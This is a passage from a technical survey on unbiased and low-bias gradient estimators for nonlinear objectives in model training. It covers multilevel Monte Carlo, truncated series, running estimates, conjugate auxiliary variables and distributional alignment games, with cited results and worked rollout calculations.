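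Vihola proves that as the number of draws grows, the variance and computation of the stratified single-term estimator match those of ordinary multilevel Monte Carlo with the same level proportions. Removing the older method's bias therefore adds almost no variance or computation in the limit. The gain from stratification over independent draws depends on the problem. In the p² example, stratification lowers the variance of the correction only from 0.078 to 0.070 per draw, because most of the noise arises within levels.

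Starting from a larger sample also reduces the variance, but every draw then takes more computation. Yang and colleagues always compute a plug-in estimate with a chosen base sample size and randomize only the levels above it.

### Random truncation of a power series

Chopin and colleagues apply random truncation to a Taylor series instead of a sequence of growing samples. For the logarithm, the series around a chosen point x₀ is

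log m = log x₀ + Σ ((−1)ᵏ⁻¹ / k) (m/x₀ − 1)ᵏ,  for k = 1, 2, 3, …

The product of k independent factors (Xᵢ/x₀ − 1) has mean (m/x₀ − 1)ᵏ. The estimator draws a random length R, takes R samples, computes the terms up to k = R, and divides each by the probability that R is at least k. The amount of computation has finite variance because it grows in proportion to R instead of doubling at each level.

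A simple version estimates the k-th term from the first k samples only. The cycling version treats the R samples as a ring and averages the product over all R possible starting points. This takes about R² multiplications, which is negligible when each sample takes a lot of computation to generate. Chopin and colleagues prove that the variance of the cycling version falls almost in inverse proportion to the average length. The variance of the simple version generally levels off above zero.

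x₀ must exceed half of m + Var(X)/m, or their condition for a finite variance fails. They recommend setting x₀ to m + Var(X)/m, estimated from a pilot sample, plus a safety margin because the estimate may be too low by chance.

Right-or-wrong rewards need no pilot to choose x₀, because m + Var(X)/m = p + (1 − p) = 1 for every p. With x₀ = 1, the series is −Σ (1 − p)ᵏ/k, and the kth product is nonzero only when k rollouts in a row fail. The variance is finite only if the average length is at least (1 − p)/p, which is 19 rollouts at p = 0.05 and 99 at p = 0.01. A trainer who does not know p cannot set this length safely for every prompt, but sampling until the first success adjusts the length to each prompt.

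In a test problem with a known log-likelihood, both series estimators were more accurate than the multilevel estimator in 2 and 5 dimensions, whether the methods used an average of 6 or 96 samples per data point. In 20 dimensions, the samples varied so much that the series would have needed an average length far above 100 million for a finite variance. Chopin and colleagues recommend using the computation to produce less noisy samples in such cases.

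### Zeros, negative estimates and kinks

The multilevel method evaluates g at averages of very few samples, starting with one. If X is a right-or-wrong reward and g is the logarithm or the reciprocal, g is infinite when every sample in the average is wrong. Starting with more samples makes this less likely but still possible. The method suits logarithms of averages of strictly positive samples, such as the probability densities in Yang and colleagues' work, but not the logarithm of a success rate p. A trainer could replace log p with log(p + ε), where ε is a small positive constant that keeps the logarithm finite at p = 0, and get an unbiased estimate of that altered objective.

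For reciprocals and ratios, Wang and Wang propose moving samples away from zero. If a sample lies within δ of zero, they add or subtract 2δ with equal probability. This leaves the mean unchanged and raises the variance by at most 4δ². However, two zero samples shifted in opposite directions still average to zero, so the method does not fully solve the problem for right-or-wrong rewards.

Most estimators of this kind can also give negative estimates of positive quantities, such as the earlier value of −0.77 for p². When Chopin and colleagues estimated the reciprocal of a positive constant at 1,024 parameter values, the simple version gave 35 negative estimates and the cycling version gave 10. Jacob and Thiéry proved in 2015 that no general method can avoid this problem. If the only inputs are unbiased estimates of m that can take any real value, no algorithm can produce unbiased estimates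 of a non-constant function of m that are never negative.

There are exceptions when the samples are restricted. For example, with yes-or-no samples, the exact estimator of p² is never negative. In training, a negative estimate of a weight such as 1/(1 + p) would reverse the update for that prompt. Replacing negative weights with zero would prevent this but reintroduce bias.

The antithetic difference loses its advantage at a kink. For an absolute value |m − c|, the difference is exactly zero when the means of both halves fall on the same side of c. When they fall on opposite sides, its size equals the distance from c to the nearer mean. If m = c, the means fall on opposite sides about half the time at every level, so the squared difference shrinks only as 2⁻ᵏ, and no choice of level probabilities keeps both the variance and the expected computation finite. If m ≠ c, the variance is finite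 but grows as m approaches c, and a penalty on the gap is meant to push m toward c.

Averaging over many prompts with different gaps is easier because few prompts lie very close to the kink. *Nested Multilevel Monte Carlo with Biased and Antithetic Sampling* (2023) gives a bound for this case that approaches 2^(−3k/2) when the estimates have enough finite moments. At that rate, the best r falls to 0.58 and the average number of samples rises to 7.3.

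Gradients of an absolute value are harder still, because the slope jumps from −1 to +1. When the two halves' averages fall on opposite sides of the jump, the gradient difference does not shrink as k grows. Averaged over prompts with different gaps, the squared difference shrinks only as 2^(−k/2), so again no r gives both finite variance and finite expected compute.

### Stopping at a top level

Capping the level is a practical remedy for the heavy tail. The telescoping sum then stops early, and the estimator has the same average as a plug-in estimate from the largest permitted sample. In the p² example, a cap of 128 samples lowers the average number of samples from 4.4 to 4.0. It leaves a bias of 0.00125, compared with 0.04 for a plug-in estimate from 4 samples.

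Truncation also makes the method usable when g is not smooth enough for the unbiased version. Ganesh and Aggarwal optimize functions of several expected rewards, assuming only that the slope of g changes at a limited rate. They use the obvious difference instead of the two halves, and draw 2^q runs of the policy with probability 2^(−q), for q = 1, 2, 3, …. If 2^q exceeds a cap, they use a single run and no correction.

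Each level below the cap adds exactly 1 run to the average, because a level that takes 2^q runs is chosen with probability 2^(−q). With a cap of 1,024 runs, the estimator therefore has the same bias as a 1,024-run estimate but uses only about 10 runs on average. Its variance is higher than that of a 1,024-run estimate, because each level also adds roughly the same amount of variance.

Ganesh and Aggarwal prove that this reduces the number of samples needed to get within ε of the optimum from order 1/ε⁴ to order 1/ε², ignoring logarithmic factors. If g has a smoother slope, they reach the same rate with a plain plug-in gradient, whose bias shrinks as 1/n. So the multilevel method does not improve the rate for a smooth function of a few overall averages.

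*Multistage Conditional Compositional Optimization* (2026) makes a similar tradeoff for expectations nested several layers deep. It truncates the estimator, which introduces a controlled bias but keeps variance and computation finite for functions with kinks. An earlier unbiased version requires smooth functions.

How much bias to accept depends on the length of training. For a class of well-behaved objectives, Yang and colleagues bound the distance from the optimum after a fixed number of steps at a fixed learning rate. The squared bias and the variance of the gradient have equal weight in this bound, so an unbiased gradient with high variance can do worse than a slightly biased one. Training for more steps at a smaller learning rate reduces the variance term but not the bias term.

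### Samples from a Markov chain

Everything so far assumes independent samples, and separate rollouts for the same prompt are independent. Some distributions are too hard to sample directly, so people usually run a Markov chain instead, a random sequence in which each state depends on the previous one and whose distribution gradually approaches the target. Even a plain average of finitely many states is usually biased, because the chain's starting state wasn't drawn from the target distribution.

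Wang and Wang combine the multilevel method with a technique by Jacob, O'Leary and Atchadé that removes this first bias with another telescoping sum. The technique runs two copies of the chain, one a step behind the other, with linked random numbers that make them eventually meet and stay together. It takes the value at a chosen step of the leading copy and adds the differences between the copies at later steps until they meet. The result, H, has exactly the target mean m, so independent copies of H can replace the samples Xᵢ in the multilevel estimator of g(m). H can be negative even when every state of the chain is positive, so the combined method fails for functions such as the square root.

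In a test with a known answer, an ordinary chain with the same running time had a bias of about 0.5 percent but a lower variance than the unbiased estimator. The unbiased estimator became more accurate only when results were averaged over more than 2,500 processors. The ordinary chain's bias was larger for a ratio of constants from a physical model of magnetism. Adding processors never brought its error below 1.5 percent at one setting or 6 percent at another, while the unbiased estimator's error kept falling.

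*Gradient-Free Approaches is a Key to an Efficient Interaction with Markovian Stochasticity* (2026) instead applies a truncated multilevel estimator to a single Markov chain. The batch can grow to as much as M times its base size, and the bound on the squared bias is inversely proportional to M. The average amount of computation grows only with the logarithm of M, but the larger batches do not reduce the variance, which depends only on the base size.

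## Multilevel gradients in training: cost and measured results

An unbiased multilevel gradient is noisier than the plug-in gradient, so training with it needs more steps, smaller steps or larger batches. The alternative is to keep the plug-in gradient and draw enough samples to make its bias small. Which option takes less compute depends on how fast the bias shrinks with more samples, how fast the differences between levels shrink, and how much compute each level requires.

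### Cost of reaching a given accuracy

Hu, Chen and He (2021), in *On the Bias-Variance-Cost Tradeoff of Stochastic Optimization*, compare the methods in these terms. They describe a problem with three numbers. Going up one level

- divides the bias by 2ᵃ,
- divides the variance of the multilevel difference by 2ᵇ,
- multiplies the cost by 2ᶜ.

When g applies separately to each prompt, each level uses twice as many rollouts as the one before, so c = 1. If g's slope is bounded and changes at a limited rate, then provably a = 1 and b = 1.

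On a convex objective, where every local minimum is also a global minimum, stochastic gradient descent needs about 1/ε² steps to come within ε of the minimum. A plug-in gradient needs about 1/ε rollouts per prompt to reduce the bias to ε, for a total of about 1/ε³ rollouts. A multilevel gradient with a capped level achieves the same bias with an average number of rollouts per prompt that grows only as log(1/ε), so the total is about 1/ε², ignoring the logarithmic factor.

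Neural networks have nonconvex objectives, for which the theory promises only a point where the gradient's length is at most ε. Getting there takes about 1/ε⁴ steps. The squared gradient bias shrinks only as 1/n under these assumptions, so each plug-in step needs 1/ε² rollouts. The table ignores constants and logarithms. (A strongly convex objective curves upward at least as fast as some parabola.)

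| Objective | Plug-in rollouts | Capped multilevel rollouts | Cost of halving ε, plug-in | Cost of halving ε, multilevel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly convex | 1/ε² | 1/ε | 4 times as many | 2 times as many |
| Convex | 1/ε³ | 1/ε² | 8 times as many | 4 times as many |
| Nonconvex | 1/ε⁶ | 1/ε⁴ | 64 times as many | 16 times as many |

The multilevel rates are better than a lower bound that Hu, Zhang and colleagues proved in 2020. They assumed that a gradient with bias ε always requires about 1/ε samples, but the multilevel construction needs only about log(1/ε).

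The plug-in gradient falls behind because extra rollouts for one prompt do not reduce the noise from sampling prompts. If the objective is g of a single overall average, a larger batch reduces both the bias and the noise. This fits Ganesh and Aggarwal's result that the multilevel method does not improve the rate for smooth functions of a few overall averages. A running estimate, covered in the next section, is another option for such objectives.

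A fully unbiased gradient requires b > c, so it cannot be used when b = c = 1. The smoother functions of the previous section have b = 2, so the unbiased version reaches the rates in the table without a cap. Hu and colleagues conclude that an unbiased gradient is not necessarily best, and in their tests the capped versions generally did better.

In those tests, every method had the same total budget and used its best settings from a grid. The synthetic problem was to find the limit of a simulation whose bias falls as 1/n when a run uses n units of computation. The regression problem had 2,000 examples with randomly perturbed inputs, and its loss was the square of the average error over the perturbations. The figures are average final errors.

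| Method | Synthetic problem | Regression |
|---|---|---|
| Plug-in | 0.56 | 6.6 |
| Ordinary multilevel (every level at each step) | 0.03 | 18.2 |
| Capped random level | 0.17 | 14.5 |
| Unbiased random level | 0.21 | 16.1 |

The plug-in gradient performed worst on the first problem and best on the second. Hu and colleagues suggest that high variance and large constants in the bounds can outweigh the better rate, especially when moderate accuracy is enough. The regression objective also squares an expectation, so two independent samples give an unbiased estimate of its gradient, and none of the four methods was the natural choice for it. Later tests on pricing, staff scheduling and contrastive learning favoured multilevel gradients more clearly.

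### Debiasing the output of an optimizer

The same construction works for any sequence of estimates that improves with more computation, including the output of an optimizer. *Stochastic Bias-Reduced Gradient Methods* (Asi, Carmon and colleagues, 2021) uses it to estimate the minimizer of a strongly convex function. Each level is a run of stochastic gradient descent twice as long as the previous one. With a cap of T steps, the estimate has the same bias bound as a full run of T steps but needs only on the order of log T gradient evaluations on average. For T = 1,000,000, that is on the order of 20 evaluations instead of a million.

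One application is minimizing the largest of N convex functions, such as the losses on N training examples. The best earlier method needed about Nε^(−2/3) + ε^(−8/3) evaluations, and the new method reduces the second term to ε⁻². If N is well below ε^(−4/3), minimizing the largest loss takes about as many evaluations as minimizing the average loss.

Asi and colleagues present the estimator mainly as a tool for proofs. They ran no experiments, and they describe the algorithm behind the maximum-loss result as impractical in its current form. Their analysis covers only convex functions, although they expect it could extend further. The estimator's variance grows only with log T, but its higher moments have no bound that holds for every T, so occasional estimates can be very far off.

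### Distributionally robust training

Distributionally robust optimization provides the most informative comparison for alignment. It trains a model to do well on the worst reweighting of its data instead of on the average. One version, conditional value at risk, averages the loss over the worst fraction α of examples. Another allows any reweighting but applies a penalty that grows with its squared distance from equal weights. Developers use these objectives to protect small subgroups in the data.

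A minibatch underestimates the robust loss on average. A batch of one example has nothing to reweight, so its robust loss equals its ordinary loss. Levy, Carmon and colleagues (2020) prove in *Large-Scale Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization* that the bias is at most of order 1/√(αn) for the worst-fraction objective and 1/n for the penalized one. These match the rates for functions with and without kinks, respectively.

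They also built a capped multilevel gradient that starts from a base batch of n₀ examples instead of one. With a maximum of n examples, it uses n₀(1 + log₂(n/n₀)) on average. For both objectives, the number of gradient evaluations the resulting algorithm needs is worst-case optimal up to logarithmic factors. The direct multilevel approach does not work for a third objective, which sets a hard limit on the reweighting instead of a penalty, because the gradient's second moment has no suitable bound. For that objective, Levy and colleagues optimize the penalized objective and the size of the penalty together.

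The experiments trained linear classifiers on features from pretrained networks. One dataset mixed 60,000 handwritten digits with 600 typed ones, and the other was ImageNet. The table shows how long each gradient took to bring the penalized objective within 2 percent of its best value. A pass means as many gradient evaluations as there are training examples.

| Gradient | ImageNet, passes | ImageNet, minutes | Digits, passes | Digits, minutes |
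|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batches of 10 | 7 | 850 | not reached | not reached |
| Batches of 50 | 5 | 116 | 107 | 24 |
| Batches of 5,000 | 5 | 16.5 | 131 | 4.4 |
| Multilevel, base of 10 | not reached | not reached | not reached | not reached |
| Full dataset | 180 | 380 | 1,680 | 37 |

The multilevel gradient performed worse than plain minibatches on both datasets. It has no bias floor, the level at which a biased method stops improving, but its variance made it so slow that it never came within 2 percent during the runs. Plain minibatches of 10 reached a bias floor on the digits. With larger batches, the bias was small for every objective except the hard-limit version on the digits.

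The measured bias in the loss agreed with the theory, but minimizing the batch objective gave a model closer to the true objective's minimizer than Levy and colleagues had expected. A bias that is nearly the same for all good models changes the reported loss much more than it changes the trained model. Before using extra compute for debiasing, a trainer should therefore check how far the bias moves the optimum. The shift can be large, as with the minibatch Wasserstein loss, or very small.

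Robust training itself helped the weakest groups. On the digits, it cut the loss of the worst subgroup by 17.5 to 27 percent compared with ordinary training, with negligible harm to average performance. On the ten worst ImageNet classes, it raised accuracy by about 4 points and lowered the loss by 5 to 10 percent, but average accuracy fell by about 1 point and average loss rose by up to 10 percent.

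### Latent-variable models

Multilevel gradients have worked better in models with hidden variables, where the objective is the logarithm of an average weight for each data point. *SUMO* (2020) randomly truncates a series for this logarithm. Models trained this way assigned higher likelihoods to test data than models trained on the usual lower bound with the same average amount of computation. However, the method is not guaranteed to have finite variance.

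Shi and Cornish (2021), in *On Multilevel Monte Carlo Unbiased Gradient Estimation for Deep Latent Variable Models*, prove that their multilevel gradients are unbiased and have finite variance under reasonable conditions. They report better results than the importance-weighted autoencoder and another debiasing method on several applications, again with equal expected computation. Ishikawa and Goda (2021) apply multilevel sampling to a statistical model's evidence, the probability of the observed data averaged over the model's unknown quantities. According to their analysis, estimating the evidence or its gradient to a given accuracy takes an order of magnitude less computation than with earlier estimators. Their experiments also showed a considerable reduction.

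The method suits these problems better than those with right-or-wrong rewards because the weights are always positive, which keeps the logarithm of their average finite.

### Clipping and adaptive step sizes

An unbiased gradient estimate can become biased if the optimizer changes it. Most large training runs clip gradients, shrinking any that exceed a chosen size. This can bias multilevel gradients because they often rely on rare, large corrections to cancel a small, frequent error. For example, an estimate that equals 1 in 99 percent of steps and −59 in the remaining 1 percent averages 0.40, but limiting it to the range from −10 to 10 raises the average to 0.89.

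Adaptive optimizers such as Adam have a related problem. They divide each gradient by an estimate of the typical gradient size, and that estimate includes the current gradient. A large correction therefore increases its own divisor, which reduces its effect.

The bias from the divisor need not prevent convergence. In *Convergence of Multi-Level Markov Chain Monte Carlo Adaptive Stochastic Gradient Algorithms*, Godichon-Baggioni, Lang and colleagues (2026) analyse capped multilevel gradients with Adagrad and AMSGrad, two optimizers of this type. They prove that, for smooth nonconvex objectives, the expected squared length of the gradient falls as 1/√N over N steps, apart from logarithmic factors, which is the usual rate for unbiased gradients. Their samples come from Markov chains, but the core of the proof relies only on bounds on the gradient's bias and moments, so similar results should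 hold for nonlinear objectives that satisfy the same bounds.

In the simplest case of Godichon-Baggioni and colleagues' theory, where the divisor stays within fixed limits, the cap on chain length must grow at least as fast as the square root of the step number. At step 10,000, a plain gradient with the same bias would need a chain of 100 states, while the multilevel gradient uses about 6 on average. For Adagrad, the analysis also requires a bound on the gradient's third moment, which measures the size of rare large values. This bound grows as the square root of the cap, while the bound on the second moment grows only as its logarithm. The researchers therefore clip the squared gradients that go into Adagrad's divisor and leave the gradient itself unclipped. A language-model trainer could do the same, but would lose ordinary clipping's protection against a single bad batch.

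### Sixteen rollouts per prompt

None of the experiments above is an alignment run on a language model, so we have to calculate how much compute such a run would need. Because generating rollouts usually takes most of that compute, the average number of rollouts per prompt is a reasonable measure of it.

Suppose a trainer can draw an average of 16 rollouts per prompt and wants to optimize p² for each prompt, with p = 0.2. The true gradient is 0.4∇p. The trainer could draw 16 rollouts for every prompt or use the multilevel gradient of Levy and colleagues. With a base of 4 and a maximum of 32, the multilevel method draws 8 rollouts for half of the prompts, 16 for a quarter and 32 for a quarter, which averages 16. A base of 2 and a maximum of 256 also averages 16 rollouts.

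For simplicity, we assume that all outputs with the property have the same score function, so the gradient depends only on the counts. The table gives the coefficient of ∇p for one prompt.

| Method | Average (true value 0.40) | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Plug-in, 16 rollouts | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Multilevel, base 4, maximum 32 | 0.45 | 1.16 |
| Same, with every rollout in the base term | 0.45 | 0.63 |
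| Multilevel, base 2, maximum 256, with every rollout in the base term | 0.41 | 1.13 |
| Leave-one-out, 16 rollouts | 0.40 | 0.43 |

The basic multilevel gradient halves the bias but makes the standard deviation 2.5 times as large. If the trainer averages over prompts like this one, the multilevel gradient has the lower mean squared error only above about 150 prompts. Much of the extra noise is avoidable, because the basic version computes its base term from only the first 4 rollouts, although every prompt has at least 8. Averaging the base term over all the rollouts in groups of 4 leaves the mean unchanged and lowers the break-even point to about 25 prompts.

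With the higher maximum, the bias almost disappears, but the rollouts are distributed very unevenly across prompts. In a typical batch of 64 prompts, 32 prompts get only 4 rollouts each, while a single prompt gets 256, a quarter of all the rollouts in the batch. The trainer also multiplies that prompt's correction by 64. The prompt is selected at random, so the extra rollouts improve its estimate whether or not its bias was large.

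Random group sizes also make the number of rollouts per batch unpredictable. With a maximum group size of 32 and independent draws, a batch of 64 prompts needs 1,024 rollouts on average, with a standard deviation of 78. Hardware set up for a fixed batch either sits partly idle or has to run an extra round. In this example, stratified draws fix the total at 1,024 by assigning exactly 32 prompts to 8 rollouts, 16 prompts to 16 and 16 prompts to 32. They work less well with a high maximum and a small batch, because the rarest levels come up less than once per batch on average.

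Leave-one-out scoring has less bias and less noise than every other method in the table, as expected for a polynomial objective. For a smooth objective with no exact estimator, the multilevel gradient's main competitor is the jackknife with 16 rollouts for every prompt. The jackknife removes the leading 1/n term of the bias, while a multilevel gradient with a maximum of 32 rollouts still has the full bias of a 32-rollout plug-in estimate. Reducing that bias requires a higher maximum, and therefore more noise or more rollouts.

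The jackknife leaves the most bias when answers are rare, and the multilevel gradient also has trouble with them. If an answer has probability p = 0.05, a base group of 4 rollouts contains no copy of it 81 percent of the time, and the logarithm or reciprocal of its observed frequency is then infinite. The multilevel gradient is most useful when the objective stays smooth and finite at small counts, and the run is long enough to average out the noise and precise enough for the jackknife's remaining bias to matter.

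## Running estimates and auxiliary variables

The methods so far estimate the inner expectation from the current step's rollouts and then discard them. But a model changes very little in one step, so rollouts from recent steps still carry information about how it behaves now. A trainer can keep that information in a running estimate. A nearly identical approach is to replace the nonlinear function with a linear one that contains an extra variable, and learn that variable alongside the model.

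### One running estimate

Suppose the trainer wants to minimize g(m), where m = E[X] is a single overall average. Stochastic compositional gradient descent, the method that Wang and colleagues analyse, keeps a number u that tracks m. Each step computes the batch mean X̄ and the usual estimate V̄ of ∇m, and then makes two updates:

u ← (1 − β)u + βX̄

θ ← θ − α g′(u) V̄

The first update makes u a weighted average of all past batch means, in which older batches count for less. The second applies the chain rule with u in place of m. The learning rate is α, and β, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly u responds to new data. Ermoliev showed that a simple scheme of this kind converges, and decades later Wang and colleagues worked out how fast.

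In the running example, with g(p) = p², p = 0.2 and batches of 8 outputs, the plug-in gradient averages 0.6∇p instead of 0.4∇p. If β = 0.1 and the model doesn't change, the running estimate u is as accurate as the mean of 152 outputs, and the gradient averages 0.42∇p. The remaining error occurs because the current batch has a weight of one tenth in u. Using the value of u from before the update removes this error.

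The gain is larger for a logarithm. At p = 0.05 and n = 16, the Taylor bias of log p shrinks from −0.59 to −0.03. Once any batch has contained the answer, u stays positive, so a later batch without the answer no longer gives log 0.

A model in training does not stand still, so u lags behind m. With β = 0.1, the data in u are on average 9 steps old. If p falls by 0.001 per step, u is about 0.009 too high. A smaller β reduces the noise but increases the lag. Wang and colleagues bound the expected squared error of u after each step:

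new error ≤ (1 − β) × old error + (C/β) × (change in parameters)² + 2Vβ²

V bounds the variance of X̄, and C bounds how fast m changes with the parameters. The change in parameters is proportional to α, so the error settles at order α²/β² + β. Both terms are small only if β is small and α is much smaller than β, which means u has to move faster than the parameters.

For convex objectives, the bound is lowest when α = k^(−3/4) and β = k^(−1/2) at step k. At step 10,000, α is 0.001 and β is 0.01. With these values, the distance from the best objective value shrinks as k^(−1/4), so halving it takes 16 times as many steps, compared with 4 times for ordinary stochastic gradient descent on a plain expectation. An accelerated version for smooth objectives needs about 11 times as many. This version offsets the lag by measuring X at parameters extrapolated beyond the current ones. For a language model,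 that would mean generating rollouts from an extrapolated copy.

Later methods closed the gap with two changes. One is momentum, a running average of the gradient estimates themselves. With it, reaching a point where the gradient's length is at most ε on a nonconvex objective takes about 1/ε⁴ samples, as it does for a plain expectation. The other is variance reduction, which adds an estimate of how far m has moved since the last step:

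u ← (1 − β)u + βX̄ + (1 − β)(X̄ − X̄_old)

X̄_old is the average that the same samples would give under the previous parameters. A language-model trainer could compute it by weighting each rollout by the ratio of its probabilities under the previous and current models. Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2026) report in *Solving Finite-sum Coupled Compositional Optimization via Multi-block-Single-probe Estimator* that the resulting method needs 1/ε³ samples for nonconvex objectives and 1/ε² for convex ones.

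Fixed datasets allow even faster convergence. *Finite-sum Composition Optimization via Variance Reduced Gradient Descent* (2016) combines running estimates with occasional passes over all the data. On strongly convex problems, the method's error shrinks by a constant factor per round. Rollouts do not form a fixed dataset, because their distribution changes with the model.

### One estimate per prompt

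If the objective applies g separately to each of N prompts, one running estimate is not enough. Wang and Yang (2022), in *Finite-Sum Coupled Compositional Stochastic Optimization*, keep a separate estimate uᵢ for every prompt or data point. Each step of their method, SOX, samples a few prompts and updates only those prompts' estimates. SOX computes the gradient from the values of uᵢ before the update and adds momentum. Storing the estimates takes one extra number per prompt.

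Wang and Yang tested SOX on ranking problems. In one, a model must score positive examples above negative ones, and the objective raises each negative example's average loss to a power, so the worst-placed negatives count most. On the covtype dataset, SOX reached a test loss of 0.516 in 4.6 seconds, and plug-in minibatches reached 0.625 in 4.2 seconds. An older method that processes all the data at every iteration took over an hour and a half and reached 0.778. The gains were smaller for image classifiers trained to maximize average precision, a measure of ranking quality. SOX scored 0.765 against 0.762 on CIFAR-10 and 0.597 against 0.582 on CIFAR-100.

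Contrastive learning gives stronger evidence. It trains a network on unlabelled images so that two altered copies of one image get similar representations and different images get dissimilar ones. The loss for each image contains the logarithm of its average similarity to all the others. SimCLR, a standard method, computes this average over only the current batch. *Provable Stochastic Optimization for Global Contrastive Learning* (Yuan, Wu and colleagues, 2022) derives an error bound for SimCLR that stays at order 1/√B for batches of B images, however long training lasts. This fits the common finding that SimCLR needs very large batches.

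SogCLR keeps a running average for each image. A network trained with it for 800 passes through ImageNet, in batches of 256, produced representations that let a linear classifier reach 69.4 percent accuracy, compared with 69.3 percent for SimCLR with batches of 8,192. All the altered copies of an image share one estimate, so SogCLR converges on a slightly different objective, but the result suggests that the difference matters little.

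SogCLR updated each image's estimate about 800 times, but language-model training often visits a prompt only a few times. With 50,000 prompts and 64 per step, each prompt comes up about once every 780 steps. On the first visit there is no stored estimate, and on the second, the stored estimate comes from the model as it was about 780 steps earlier. If the objective is the average of log p, each prompt's weight is 1/p, where p is its success rate. If p has risen from 0.2 to 0.6 since the last visit, the stored estimate gives the prompt a weight of 5, when the correct weight is about 1.7.

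Wang and Yang's theoretical bound depends on N in the same way. At each step, it multiplies the average squared error of the estimates by 1 − βB/(4N), where B is the number of prompts per step, then adds terms for noise and drift. With the numbers above and β = 0.1, halving the initial squared error under this bound takes about 22,000 steps, or 28 passes through the prompts. The bound is pessimistic, but even without noise or drift, halving the squared error takes three or four visits to each prompt.

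Jiang and colleagues try to correct for the missed steps. When a prompt is sampled, they measure how much the prompt's average changed in the latest step and multiply that change by a factor slightly larger than N/B. In this example the factor is 868. This treats the average as having changed by a similar amount in every step since the last visit. Any noise in the measured change grows by the same factor, so the theory holds only if that noise shrinks along with the step size. In their experiments, which support the method, they train classifiers on several tasks at once, not language models.

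With the correction, the method needs either 1/ε⁴ samples, regardless of N, or N/ε³ samples. If g is quadratic, the second figure drops to 1/ε³. However, trainers need this improvement least for quadratic objectives, which already have exact estimators.

### Prompts that appear only once

If prompts never repeat, a trainer has no earlier estimates to reuse. Hu and colleagues study this problem, called conditional stochastic optimization, and compute the plug-in gradient from a new group of n rollouts for each prompt. For convex objectives with a smooth g, the groups can start small and grow as the square root of the step number, reaching 100 rollouts at step 10,000. For nonconvex objectives, kinks in g raise the total from 1/ε⁶ to 1/ε⁸ rollouts, so halving ε takes 256 times as many rollouts instead of 64.

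He and Kasiviswanathan (2023), in *Debiasing Conditional Stochastic Optimization*, reduce the bias by extrapolation. They split the rollouts that estimate the slope into two halves with means A and B, and replace g′(X̄) with

2g′(X̄) − ½(g′(A) + g′(B))

This is the jackknife with sample sizes n and n/2, applied to the slope, so for a smooth enough g the bias is again of order 1/n². For example, the slope of g(p) = log(1 + p) at p = 0.2 is 0.833. With 8 rollouts, the plug-in slope averages 0.845 and the extrapolated slope averages 0.834.

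Reducing the gradient bias to ε then requires only about 1/√ε rollouts per prompt, compared with 1/ε² in Hu and colleagues' analysis. At ε = 0.01, that is 10 rollouts instead of 10,000, up to constants. Part of this improvement comes from the stronger smoothness assumption. Under that assumption, and with separate rollouts for ∇m, the plug-in bias shrinks as 1/n, so 1/ε rollouts would be enough without extrapolation.

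The table compares the total number of rollouts each method needs on a nonconvex objective with a smooth g, omitting constants and logarithmic factors. Methods with lower totals generally need stronger assumptions. The total for multilevel gradients with variance reduction comes from Hu and colleagues' 2024 paper on multilevel methods.

| Method | Total rollouts | Needs repeated prompts |
|---|---|---|
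| Plug-in | 1/ε⁶ | No |
| Extrapolation | 1/ε^4.5 | No |
| Extrapolation with variance reduction | 1/ε^3.5 | No |
| Capped multilevel | 1/ε⁴ | No |
| Capped multilevel with variance reduction | 1/ε³ | No |
| Running estimates (SOX) | N/ε⁴ | Yes |
| Running estimates, corrected for missed steps | 1/ε⁴ or N/ε³ | Yes |

By these rates, running estimates are never better than multilevel gradients. In practice, though, they use the same small group size for every prompt and avoid the rare, large corrections that make multilevel gradients noisy. They are most attractive when the objective depends on a few averages that every batch helps to estimate, or when training passes through the same prompts many times. For prompts that appear only once or twice, extrapolation is simpler.

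### A linear objective with an extra variable

The second approach starts from a fact about convex functions. A convex curve lies above all its tangent lines and touches each of them. Its height at m is therefore the height of the highest tangent line there. A tangent line with slope u has height um − g*(u), where the constant g*(u), called the convex conjugate of g, makes the line touch the curve. So

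g(m) = max over u of (um − g*(u))

and the best u is the slope g′(m). For g(m) = m², the tangent line at a point a is 2am − a². Writing u = 2a gives

m² = max over u of (um − u²/4)

At m = 0.2, the best u is 0.4, and the formula gives 0.08 − 0.04 = 0.04. With u = 0.3 it gives 0.0375, slightly too low.

For any fixed u, the expression is linear in m, so ordinary policy gradients work. Each rollout contributes uXᵢ to the loss, and the gradient estimate is unbiased for any number of rollouts. The slope with respect to u is m − u/2, which X̄ − u/2 estimates without bias. The nonlinearity is now in u²/4, which the trainer can compute without sampling.

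Concave functions work the same way with a minimum:

log m = min over u of (um − 1 − log u)

The best u is 1/m. At a success rate of 0.05, it is 20, the weight that maximum likelihood gives to such a prompt.

The price is a second optimization that may work against the first. To minimize a convex g, the trainer has to minimize over the model's parameters while maximizing over u. Standard methods for min-max problems come with guarantees if the objective is convex in one variable and concave in the other. Wang and colleagues point out that this generally fails here unless m is a linear function of the parameters, which it is not for a neural network. (Min-max methods for fairness between groups have a similar structure.)

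Learning u is closely related to keeping a running estimate. For the square, gradient ascent on u with step size 2β is

u ← u + 2β(X̄ − u/2) = (1 − β)u + 2βX̄

so u/2 follows exactly the running average from before. Wang and Yang show that this holds more generally: with a suitable update rule, the auxiliary variable always equals the slope of g at the running estimate. Auxiliary variables therefore have the same problem with prompts that rarely return.

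One way around this is to learn u as a function of the prompt, so that similar prompts share information. Hu and colleagues describe a 2017 method by Dai and others that does this when there is only one sample per prompt. They object that the method requires g to be convex and the inner quantity to be linear in the parameters. Someone training a language model could still try using a network to predict u from the prompt, much as proximal policy optimization uses one to predict rewards, but prediction errors would bias the gradient.

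### The distributional alignment game

In *Distributional Alignment Games for Answer-Level Fine-Tuning*, Mohri and colleagues apply the conjugate formula to a model's whole distribution of final answers. For each prompt they minimize a convex function R of that distribution, plus τ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence from a reference model π₀, a penalty on moving away from it. The conjugate formula introduces one auxiliary variable u(z) for each answer z. They write it as −τ log q(z), where q is itself a probability distribution over answers, called the target. Training then alternates between two steps:

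1. The target step holds the model fixed and finds the q that maximizes the game's objective.
2. The policy step holds q fixed and trains the model with the reward τ log q(z), minus the penalty for leaving the reference model.

The second step is ordinary reinforcement learning, and its exact solution is

π(y) ∝ π₀(y) q(answer of y)

All chains of reasoning that end in the same answer change in probability by the same factor, so there is no need to sum over the chains that lead to an answer. At the game's equilibrium, the model is the exact optimum of the original objective.

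R determines the target. For an ordinary reward r, the target is fixed and proportional to exp(r/τ). For diversity, R is the negative entropy, and the best target is proportional to p(z)^(−1/τ), which gives rare answers more weight. The reward is then −log p(z) plus a constant. Mohri and colleagues use this result to justify rewarding an answer by the negative logarithm of its frequency in the group, which earlier work had proposed on intuition.

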